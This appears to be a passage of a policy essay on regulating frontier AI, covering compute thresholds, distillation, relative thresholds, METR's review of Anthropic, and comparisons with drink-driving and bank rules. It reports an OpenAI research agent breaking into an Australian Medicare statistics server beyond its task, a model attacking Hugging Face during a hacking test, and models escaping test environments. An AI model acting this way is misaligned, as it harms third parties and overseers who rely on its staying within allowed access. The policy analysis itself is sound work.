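Ansari gives a hypothetical case in which a model that answers immediately needs 10^26 training operations to reach a given ability, while one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length needs only 10^24. Whether the smaller model saves compute overall depends on how many answers are needed. If the larger model uses 10^15 operations per answer and the smaller one needs 10^18 to match it, the extra operations cancel the 9.9 × 10^25 saved in training after about 99 million answers.

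A popular chatbot might reach that number in a day, so its developer would do better to train the larger model. A criminal group that needs 10,000 good answers would use 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to train the larger model. Users with a few important questions, such as attackers or laboratories using AI for their own research, therefore gain most from heavy computing at the time of use. These are also the users lawmakers should worry about when they write laws on catastrophic risk.

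Having a model try a problem many times helps most when the answers are easy to check, as with computer code that either runs or fails. It helps less with a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to test.

### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation can also make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. Suppose a laboratory trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 operations, then uses its answers to train a smaller model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training the smaller model takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It can gain much of the larger model's ability, although the compute counted toward a threshold is about 40 times lower.

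When a model is distilled from a larger one, the EU lets the provider leave the larger model's training compute out of the total, and SB 53 does not mention distillation. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe covers models distilled from a frontier model, as does a bill in Arizona. This closes much of the gap when a company distils its own model. It helps less when a foreign competitor collects a model's answers through ordinary customer accounts, because someone would have to prove where the training data came from.

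Ansari lists further methods that Pistillo and Villalobos had identified for avoiding a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a trained model into a larger one. A law can deal with some of these by counting the compute used for the original model, as the EU does when a provider starts from another model's weights. This works only if the provider can find out how much was used.

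### What two early critics expected

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, and Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper on covering developers by size, both criticised compute thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker called the thresholds shortsighted because they leave out gains at the time of use and rely on a stable relationship between training compute and ability. The thresholds that states have adopted since then still leave out computing at the time of use, and McCandlish's statement fits her doubts about stability.

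Hooker also argued that more training compute does not always bring more risk, which is harder to confirm. Strong models below 10^26 show that compute is a loose guide. But developers differ in data, design and method, so these models would exist even if every model became more dangerous with more compute. Ansari agrees with much of Hooker's criticism but still thinks training thresholds are useful for a first screening.

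In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball contrasts compute thresholds with US banking law, which imposes heavier rules on larger banks. Companies generally want to grow, but compute is a cost, so AI developers want to use less of it whatever the law requires. A threshold gives them one more reason to do so. He pointed to an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth of its parameters. He expected smaller companies to keep matching the leaders' abilities with much less compute.

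He was right about efficiency, but it is less clear that thresholds added to the incentive, because saving money seems to be reason enough. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that a developer might stop training just below the line and release a worse model to avoid regulation, but neither they nor Ball name a company that has done so. Complying with SB 53 costs little compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, and Anthropic supports a lower line than the one many of its models fall under.

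Ball predicted that governments would either keep raising the threshold, which would then cover only the largest companies, or leave it near 10^26, where it would eventually cover much of the industry. Governments have so far left it alone, but according to the Carnegie Endowment's article, only a few models had exceeded 10^26 by October 2025, a year and a half after Ball wrote. The threshold has missed leading models before it could cover ordinary ones. Ball's second path better describes the EU's lower threshold.

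Later events have weakened one of Ball's supporting claims. He doubted the value of covering only the largest companies because, he argued, they took safety seriously and tested their models thoroughly. But the attack on Hugging Face came from one of those companies during such a test. The Governor of California also cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

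### How many models will cross the lines

The opposite complaint is that fixed thresholds will soon cover too many models. The most detailed forecast is in Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26, with a 90% range of 45 to 148 for the higher threshold. They also expect the number of new models crossing each threshold to grow every year.

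The forecast first projects the total compute that companies will devote to AI, assuming it will grow about fourfold a year. It then sets the share used to train models for release, and divides that among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Large models have used most training compute. In 2023, about 90% went to models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest.

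When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, Epoch AI's data had about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. The count above 10^25 had risen to 33 by the middle of that year. Reaching the forecast of 165 by the end of 2028 would take growth of about 58% a year, which seems plausible. The forecast of 81 models above 10^26 is less reliable, because the count would have to nearly triple every year. McCandlish's statement also counts against it, since a leading laboratory has released several new models without adding to the count above 10^26.

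The number of models that a law covers could differ from both forecasts. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU does not regulate models available only in other places, such as China, and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models. Either exclusion would make the legal number smaller. Companies that modify other developers' models could make it larger, as could the many less prominent models missing from Epoch AI's data.

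A large number of covered models also suggests over-inclusion but doesn't prove it. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP will be far behind the leaders in 2028, but if the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, it will match what a model trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP could do in 2025. If models of that ability are harmless, the EU will burden the developers of perhaps a hundred models unnecessarily. If they can help someone break into company networks, the EU will be right to cover them, and the main problem will be whether the Commission has enough staff.

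### Lowering or revising the line

An invented year of model releases makes the effects of different repairs easier to compare.

| Training compute | Models released | Dangerous models among them |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^27 | 5 | 3 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 15 | 5 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 60 | 9 |
| Below 10^25 | 900 | 3 |

A compute threshold of 10^26 covers 20 models, 12 of them harmless, and misses 12 dangerous ones. Lowering it to 10^25 reduces the number of dangerous models missed to 3 but raises the number of harmless models covered to 63. The share of covered models that are dangerous falls from two in five to about one in five.

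Lowering the threshold would also help only temporarily. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes just under 10^26 operations now will take less than 10^25 in about three years, so lawmakers would face the same problem again around 2030.

Setting several thresholds with different consequences can ease the trade-off. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies bans certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if they train mainly on biological data. Above 10^23, certain deals only require a notification. A frontier law could similarly require a short report at 10^25 and a full safety framework at 10^26. The lower threshold would still cover many harmless models, but the burden on each developer would be small.

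Another remedy is to revise the threshold regularly. The Institute for Law & AI recommends stating the law's purpose in the text, reviewing the threshold at set intervals, and naming a capable body with access to the necessary information and expertise to update it. The purpose determines whether the threshold should rise or fall. Lowering it to keep pace with better algorithms catches dangerous models but also more harmless ones, while raising it to cover only the most advanced models reduces the regulatory burden but lets more dangerous models through.

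Reviews also lag behind the technology. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a threshold that is correct when it takes effect will be four times too high at a review two years later. The FRONTIER Act would not let officials lower its thresholds, so its reviews could not correct that error. California's first official recommendations are due within weeks of McCandlish's statement.

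### A line tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also forecast that a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays steady because it depends on how companies divide their compute and hardly at all on the total. Suppose the largest run takes 20% of a year's training compute, and all the models within a factor of ten of it, including the largest, take 90%. Together they use 4.5 times as much compute as the largest run. If they average 30% of its size, there are 4.5 ÷ 0.3 = 15 of them. If every company doubled its compute and divided it the same way, there would still be 15.

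Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run largely prevents a growing caseload, but it misses more of the efficient models. A tenth of Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations is 4.6 × 10^25, so in early 2025 a relative threshold would have covered a model trained with 8 × 10^25. If the largest run then grew fourfold in a year, the threshold would rise to about 1.8 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 8 × 10^25 would not be covered, even though better algorithms would have made it more capable than the earlier one. In the hypothetical year above, a largest run of 10^28 would put the threshold at 10^27. The law would then burden only two harmless models, but would miss 17 of the 20 dangerous ones.

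A relative threshold also depends on how much compute the largest training run used, which developers often keep secret. Companies would have to report their largest runs to a regulator, which could then publish the resulting threshold. One exceptionally large run would raise the threshold for everyone, so a company's rivals could drop out of coverage without changing their models. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a ceiling, for example by covering every model trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute or 10^26 operations, whichever is lower. But a ceiling would bring back some of the growth in the number of covered models that the relative threshold was meant to avoid.

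### Other measures

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn want a clear line because they think a qualitative, multi-part test would create too much uncertainty. They mention test scores, revenue, number of users, number of parameters and uses as alternatives to compute but don't recommend one.

Parameter count looks like a worse measure than compute because it ignores the amount of training data. By parameter count, the Cohere model that beat GPT-4 would have looked 18 times less significant, and a mixture-of-experts model would look larger than it effectively is. A law based on parameters would miss small models with a lot of training and cover large ones with little.

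User numbers are a good measure of some harms, such as mass manipulation, and a threshold based on them exempts obscure research models. But a model still in testing has no users, so such a threshold would have missed the unreleased model involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Laws based on use would have missed it too. Colorado's SB24-205, for instance, covers decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, so it applies to many harmless office programs but not to hacking tests. A revenue threshold would have covered OpenAI but would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

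OpenAI has recently suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. A base model is one that has only been through pre-training. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is when it predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the geometric mean is about 0.18 and the perplexity is about 5.7, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 5.7 equally likely tokens.

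OpenAI offered perplexity as a way to follow progress, and using it as a legal threshold would go a step further. A perplexity threshold would miss fewer efficiently trained models than a compute threshold, because a more efficient design lowers perplexity even if the number of operations stays the same. But perplexity does not reflect improvements made after pre-training, including those from reinforcement learning, tools and long reasoning, so the threshold would still miss models like o1 whose strength comes mainly from those stages. The score also depends on the text that testers choose, and a developer could improve it by training on that text.

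Regulators could instead monitor the computing used to run models. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it, and finds that companies already sell or run the basic technology for 15 of them. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing. This would catch some people who get dangerous results from a modest model, but it would also put many ordinary customers under surveillance. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training runs. None of the 20 methods works adequately against a deployer with a state's resources, and those that depend on cloud companies stop being effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

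LawAI advises keeping compute as the first filter and combining it with capability tests, exemptions and tiers. Suppose a regulator in the invented year covers all 80 models above 10^25 and exempts any that pass a good capability test. If the test wrongly clears one of the 17 dangerous models among them and correctly clears 57 of the 63 harmless ones, the law burdens 6 harmless models and misses 4 dangerous ones, 3 of which were never tested because they fell below the line. Both errors are smaller than with a line at 10^26 alone, but this approach requires 80 careful tests a year.

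## Whether regulators can judge conduct

A regulator that exempts models because they did well on tests has to judge whether the developers tested them properly. A law based entirely on conduct requires many more such judgements. To make them well, an authority needs four things, all of which events in 2026 tested: information about what a developer did, staff with the skill and independence to interpret it, enough time, and a standard that the developer could have known beforehand.

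### What METR saw inside Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data before it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes long passages from the assessment.

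The data from Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in the pace. Adding the unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. A regulator who waited for releases would have missed this evidence.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, while other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose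 evidence.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

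That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't rule out showing them to a regulator. Under Illinois's audit rule, officials can get the auditor's full report while the public gets a summary. Two other limits would matter more to a regulator. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR was also there by invitation, and a company with something to hide would be less likely to invite a reviewer.

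### What a company says about itself

METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

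METR said Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

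If a prosecutor had treated the public sentence as a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, Anthropic would have answered that 1.97 is less than 2 and that its own staff suspected even 1.97 was too high. The prosecutor would probably have lost. An expert with both versions can see that the emphasis was misleading, but it would be hard to punish a company for emphasis. Without the private version, nobody outside Anthropic could have asked whether the public sentence was misleading.

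METR had earlier found a different kind of weakness in Anthropic's February report. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence of the overall risk. Anyone who could read how Anthropic ran the survey could criticize this reasoning, so a skilled regulator could have made the same criticism.

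Some facts are unknown even to the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the personal site ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so an inspector who read its documents during those months would have found nothing wrong. Finding such a gap requires testing the classifiers, which is a different skill from reading reports.

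### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of the Australian government, which learned of it almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then found a way to make the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, run its commands without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

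The agent got into the portal on 18 June, US time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal. OpenAI said it had spent the four weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

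Reporting deadlines like those in US state law would have shortened the delay only partly. SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody died or was seriously harmed. The table assumes that each deadline applied anyway and ran from 12 August.

| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Days before OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 |
| 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | 15 August | 26 |
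| Two days (California's November proposal) | 14 August | 27 |

Even the strictest deadline does not cover the first 55 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agent had done. Whether that was careless depends on the monitoring OpenAI had in June, what better monitoring would have cost, and what other developers were doing. A regulator would need records from several companies to judge this.

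A company's own disclosure rules may not help either. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases, but the Medicare breach was not among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that incidents affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", which allows more time for security reasons. Delaying publication makes sense while a flaw can still be exploited, but that is also a reason to tell the victim quickly, since the victim has to fix the flaw.

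The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on the fifth day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials took nine days to hear about it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An incident-reporting law needs an office that can recognise an important report, and in September Australia had no reliable way to get one from the inbox to the people who would decide what to do.

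### Who has the skill, and who pays them

California has chosen to rely on developers' expertise and check their work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on how to put SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning. Developers disclose the evidence behind their risk management, government bodies verify the claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules. The report adds that California still needs a stronger body of evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that could fully automate AI research.

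At present the people able to verify such claims mostly work at a few small nonprofits, and their tools are limited. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, called the situation "a mess" in the same piece and said that the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

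The limits of testing count against capability thresholds at least as much as against judgements of conduct. An inspector can find out whether a developer monitored its agents, or how many employees could copy the model's weights, without predicting what the model will do in the world. Judging whether those precautions were enough is harder, and the weakness of testing matters there.

The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. When Amodei proposed in September to embed outside evaluators in every frontier company, he named METR as an example and compared the role to bank supervision. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence and staff for this role and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre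 that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied. METR takes no payment for its work and is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

METR's published criticism is evidence against the stronger version of this charge. In May it said publicly that an Anthropic report did not support its conclusion, and in November that another understated an important trend. Gyges wrote before the November reviews appeared. The point about authority still stands, because METR works on whatever terms it can agree with each company. For a lightweight review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed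 publication, but it made no redactions. METR had far more access for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no redactions important to its conclusions except those it listed.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn, saying they had violated policies on handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that. Either way, other employees may now be more careful, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who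 report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities, but it may not protect someone who talks to a private evaluator.

There are so few experts that they move between policy work, AI companies and government. Of the 18 writers and advisers named in *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. A third now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Regulators will therefore often be judging the work of former colleagues or possible future employers. Such ties do not prove bias, and the state gains from hiring people who understand the field.

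Governments already rely on this small group. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told a subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have done. The day before, six companies had promised the White House that they would work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR points out that no uniform rules govern such work, so a company can meet the promise with either a demanding or an undemanding evaluator.

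### How long an assessment takes

METR needed about 11 weeks of access to study one question at one company. A regulator that repeated the study at six companies twice a year would need 6 × 2 × 11 = 132 team-weeks, or about three teams working all year. Equally deep studies of four kinds of risk would take about eleven teams. A government could pay for that. Kaplow's argument that standards suit rare cases applies here, because there are few enough companies to study one at a time.

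The pace of the technology is a bigger problem than the cost. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, an 11-week study spans what used to be 22 weeks of progress, and the company may already have replaced the models it describes. A quicker study could have reached the wrong answer, because METR's view of the obstacles to further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. Evaluators who stay inside the company would start each new assessment with most of the background they need. That is the best reason for Amodei's proposal, as long as someone other than the company can decide whether they stay.

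### Two releases decided case by case

In June 2026, the US government halted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under its export-control powers, which exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Access returned about three weeks later. OpenAI then limited the first release of its July model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

Neither decision was based on a published threshold. Executive Order 14409 had set up a voluntary testing scheme in early June, but its classified benchmark was not due until August. A developer who read the order when it was issued could reasonably have expected the government to ask for early access, but would have had little reason to expect officials to use a different power to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

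This kind of uncertainty costs customers money even when interruptions are short. Suppose a company runs its customer service on a frontier model, and each new model has a one in five chance of a 21-day suspension. The expected interruption is 0.2 × 21 = 4.2 days per release, much less than a fixed 14-day wait before every release. But the company can plan around the fixed wait by keeping its old model for two more weeks. To guard against a suspension, it has to maintain a second supplier all year. The fixed wait can therefore be cheaper for customers, even though it delays more releases.

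Anthropic and OpenAI lacked a published intervention trigger stating the grounds on which officials could halt or limit a model, how long the measure could last and how to contest it. A compute threshold for scope would not have solved this problem, because any sensible scope trigger would cover their newest models. A law can set these terms without a compute threshold, as the FRONTIER Act partly does with its written findings and 45-day limit.

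The two cases do not prove that officials decided wrongly either. That depends on what they knew about the models, and a government that waits for a complete rule may act too late. Speed also helped Anthropic once the government changed its mind, since access returned within weeks, whereas the EU has kept its 10^25 line despite pressure since 2025 to move it. Discretion is most troubling when the company is already in a dispute with the officials who exercise it, as Anthropic was with the administration. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell a judgement about danger from a reprisal, and honest officials cannot easily clear themselves of suspicion.

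### Judging after the harm

Courts work more slowly but have better tools for finding facts. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, about four months after the breach. In a lawsuit, both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that withholds evidence. METR had none of these powers at Anthropic. Because OpenAI has published its own account of the attack, much of the argument may be about what safeguards a developer should have when it switches off a model's filters to test its hacking skills.

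A ruling on that point would give other developers definite guidance, for instance that limiting a test environment to a single link to a package service is not enough protection. That guidance would come after the damage, as Kaplow's account of standards predicts, and would be of little use for other dangers such as automated research. A settlement could leave the legal question open.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much broader suit in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reports, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders. Those warnings are useful evidence that the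 danger was foreseeable, but they don't show that any one company was careless. The suit would also have the court treat five developers alike despite large differences in their conduct. A judge would have to weigh the risks and benefits of the whole technology without a particular accident to examine, which judges usually leave to legislatures.

California's suit also shows that SB 53 has contributed little to judging conduct so far. The state had concluded that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, so the most prominent incident of the law's first year produced no ruling on whether a developer had followed its own framework. In November, the Carnegie report still described California as being at the beginning of implementation.

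Even if a regulator finds a violation, the penalty might be too small to deter the developer. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A company that could save $10 million by ignoring part of its framework would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught, unless the violation was repeated or damaged its reputation. By contrast, the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million.

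### What courts and safety agencies have

Supporters of conduct-based regulation can point out that authorities routinely judge conduct in complicated industries. Courts hear testimony from other surgeons to decide whether a surgeon took reasonable care. They can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for coal barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners had not yet adopted radios, but Hand ruled that an entire industry can be too slow to take up a sensible precaution.

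This is a good answer to the complaint that the AI industry has no settled customs to judge developers by. It works best for precautions as simple as a radio, such as cutting an agent off from the internet during a hacking test, or telling a victim about a break-in within days. It is weaker when experts disagree about whether a precaution works, as they do about ways of making a highly capable model trustworthy.

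Safety agencies also have powers that AI evaluators mostly lack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each operating nuclear plant, and bank examiners can see a bank's records without being invited. Federal law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave their agency. The European Commission has some of these powers and has been able to demand information and test models since August. US officials still depend largely on what developers volunteer or a court orders them to hand over.

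Aviation investigators also have flight recorders, which airliners must carry, so evidence exists after a crash whatever the airline chose to write down. Similar records would have helped in the Medicare case. OpenAI discovered what its agent had done by going back through old runs. A rule requiring developers to keep agent logs in a common format for a fixed period would make it much easier to judge their conduct later. The rule would also be easy to write, because lawmakers would not have to decide in advance which actions by an agent are careless.

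Bank supervisors can fail even when they have access, training and established standards. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023. Its examiners had identified many of its weaknesses but did not force the bank to fix them in time.

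## How fixed thresholds have worked in other fields

The safeguards that failed at Silicon Valley Bank included its examiners and a size threshold in US law. The bank was too small for the law to require the strictest supervision. Lawmakers have used fixed thresholds like this one for decades, long enough for researchers and courts to see how well they work.

### Blood-alcohol limits

A blood-alcohol limit makes it an offence to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood, however well the person drives. In the early 1970s, US states that used blood measurements presumed that a driver above a certain level, usually 0.15 grams per decilitre, was drunk unless other evidence showed otherwise. States later made the measurement decisive and lowered the limit to 0.10, then to 0.08. Oregon and Utah adopted 0.08 in 1983. In 2000, Congress voted to withhold some highway money from states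 that had not adopted that limit, and the last of them, Minnesota, changed its law in 2005.

Scherer and Fell (2019), in *Effectiveness of lowering the blood alcohol concentration (BAC) limit for driving*, estimated the nationwide effect of lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.08, using data from 1982 to 2014. For each state, they divided the number of drinking drivers in fatal crashes by the number of sober ones. Safer cars and better roads should protect both groups, so a fall in this ratio is better evidence of a fall in drink-driving than a fall in deaths is. After allowing for seat-belt laws, unemployment and other factors, they found that the lower limit reduced the ratio by 10.4%. In a state with 300 drinking drivers and 400 sober ones in fatal crashes each year, that would mean about 31 fewer drinking drivers.

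The ratio fell in 38 of 51 jurisdictions, though only 20 of the reductions were statistically significant. It fell for drivers both above and below 0.08, so the new limit seems to have made people more cautious about drinking and driving in general, including many whose blood alcohol level was legal before and after the change.

Economists disagree about the size of the effect. *Does setting limits save lives?* (Dee, 2001) estimated that a nationwide 0.08 limit would prevent at least 1,200 deaths a year. *Drunk Driving Legislation and Traffic Fatalities* (Freeman, 2005) found no evidence that the 0.08 limit had reduced deaths. Both studies compared states over time, but Freeman had several more years of data. In a later version, Freeman noted that more than 30 states adopted the limit in the early 2000s while alcohol's share of traffic deaths stayed the same.

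Scotland's experience is a further reason for caution. The country lowered its blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05 in December 2014, while England and Wales kept theirs at 0.08. *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2019) found that the change did not reduce accidents in Scotland, and suggested that the police may not have enforced the new limit enough.

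### Cannabis limits

Some US states have copied the alcohol rule for cannabis and other drugs. *Per Se Drugged Driving Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Rees, 2012) compared states with and without such laws from 1990 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on traffic deaths. States with the laws had about 11% fewer traffic deaths per person, but the difference shrank to 1.5% when the study compared each state with itself over time and allowed for national trends. With all controls included, the estimate was a 0.8% increase, with a margin of error that allows for a reduction of at most about 3%.

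This study cannot show that the cannabis laws failed because blood levels are a poor proxy for impairment, since most of the laws set no limit for cannabis and instead banned driving with any detectable trace of an illegal drug. Anderson and Rees did not know why the laws had no effect, but offered several possible explanations. Drivers may not have heard of the laws or may not have cared. A zero-tolerance law also gives someone who has already smoked a little no reason to stop there, even though heavy users are more dangerous drivers.

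Blood tests are better evidence about THC levels as a proxy for impaired driving. Researchers asked 190 regular cannabis users to abstain for at least 48 hours, then measured their blood levels of THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes* reports that many were still over the legal limits for driving.

| Legal limit for THC in blood | Share of participants at or above it after abstaining |
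|---|---|
| Zero tolerance (0.5 ng/mL or more) | 43% |
| 2 ng/mL | 24% |
| 5 ng/mL, the limit in Washington state | 5.3% |

Drivers above the THC limits did no worse in a simulator than those below them. *Short-term residual effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance*, which seems to cover much the same group, reports a practically zero correlation (−0.05) between THC level and driving score. The tests show that a driver can be well over the limit and drive normally, but they took place after abstinence, so they do not show whether a high level right after smoking predicts bad driving.

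Raising the limit would spare more sober users but miss more people who had recently smoked. Six hours after smoking, participants' THC levels were typically only 0.5 ng/mL higher than before, so a blood sample taken long after a crash may reveal little about recent use. NHTSA (2010), the US road safety agency, concluded there was no scientific basis for choosing a drug concentration that indicates impairment.

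Alcohol levels are a better guide to danger than cannabis levels, partly because drunk drivers underestimate their impairment and take more risks. Research reviewed by Anderson and Rees finds that drivers who have used cannabis tend to overestimate their impairment and compensate for it. A per se rule therefore cannot work much better than the proxy it relies on, and the Scottish result suggests that it can work worse.

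### Bank size and Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed chose fairly light rules for most banks in that range.

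Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. Its assets were well above the original threshold throughout but never reached the new one. Its first Fed stress test was due in 2024. In March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day, and the bank failed.

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank first, calling its failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". Senior managers did not control basic interest-rate and liquidity risks, and the board did not hold them to account. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve also blamed its own supervisors, who did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew and did too little about the ones they found.

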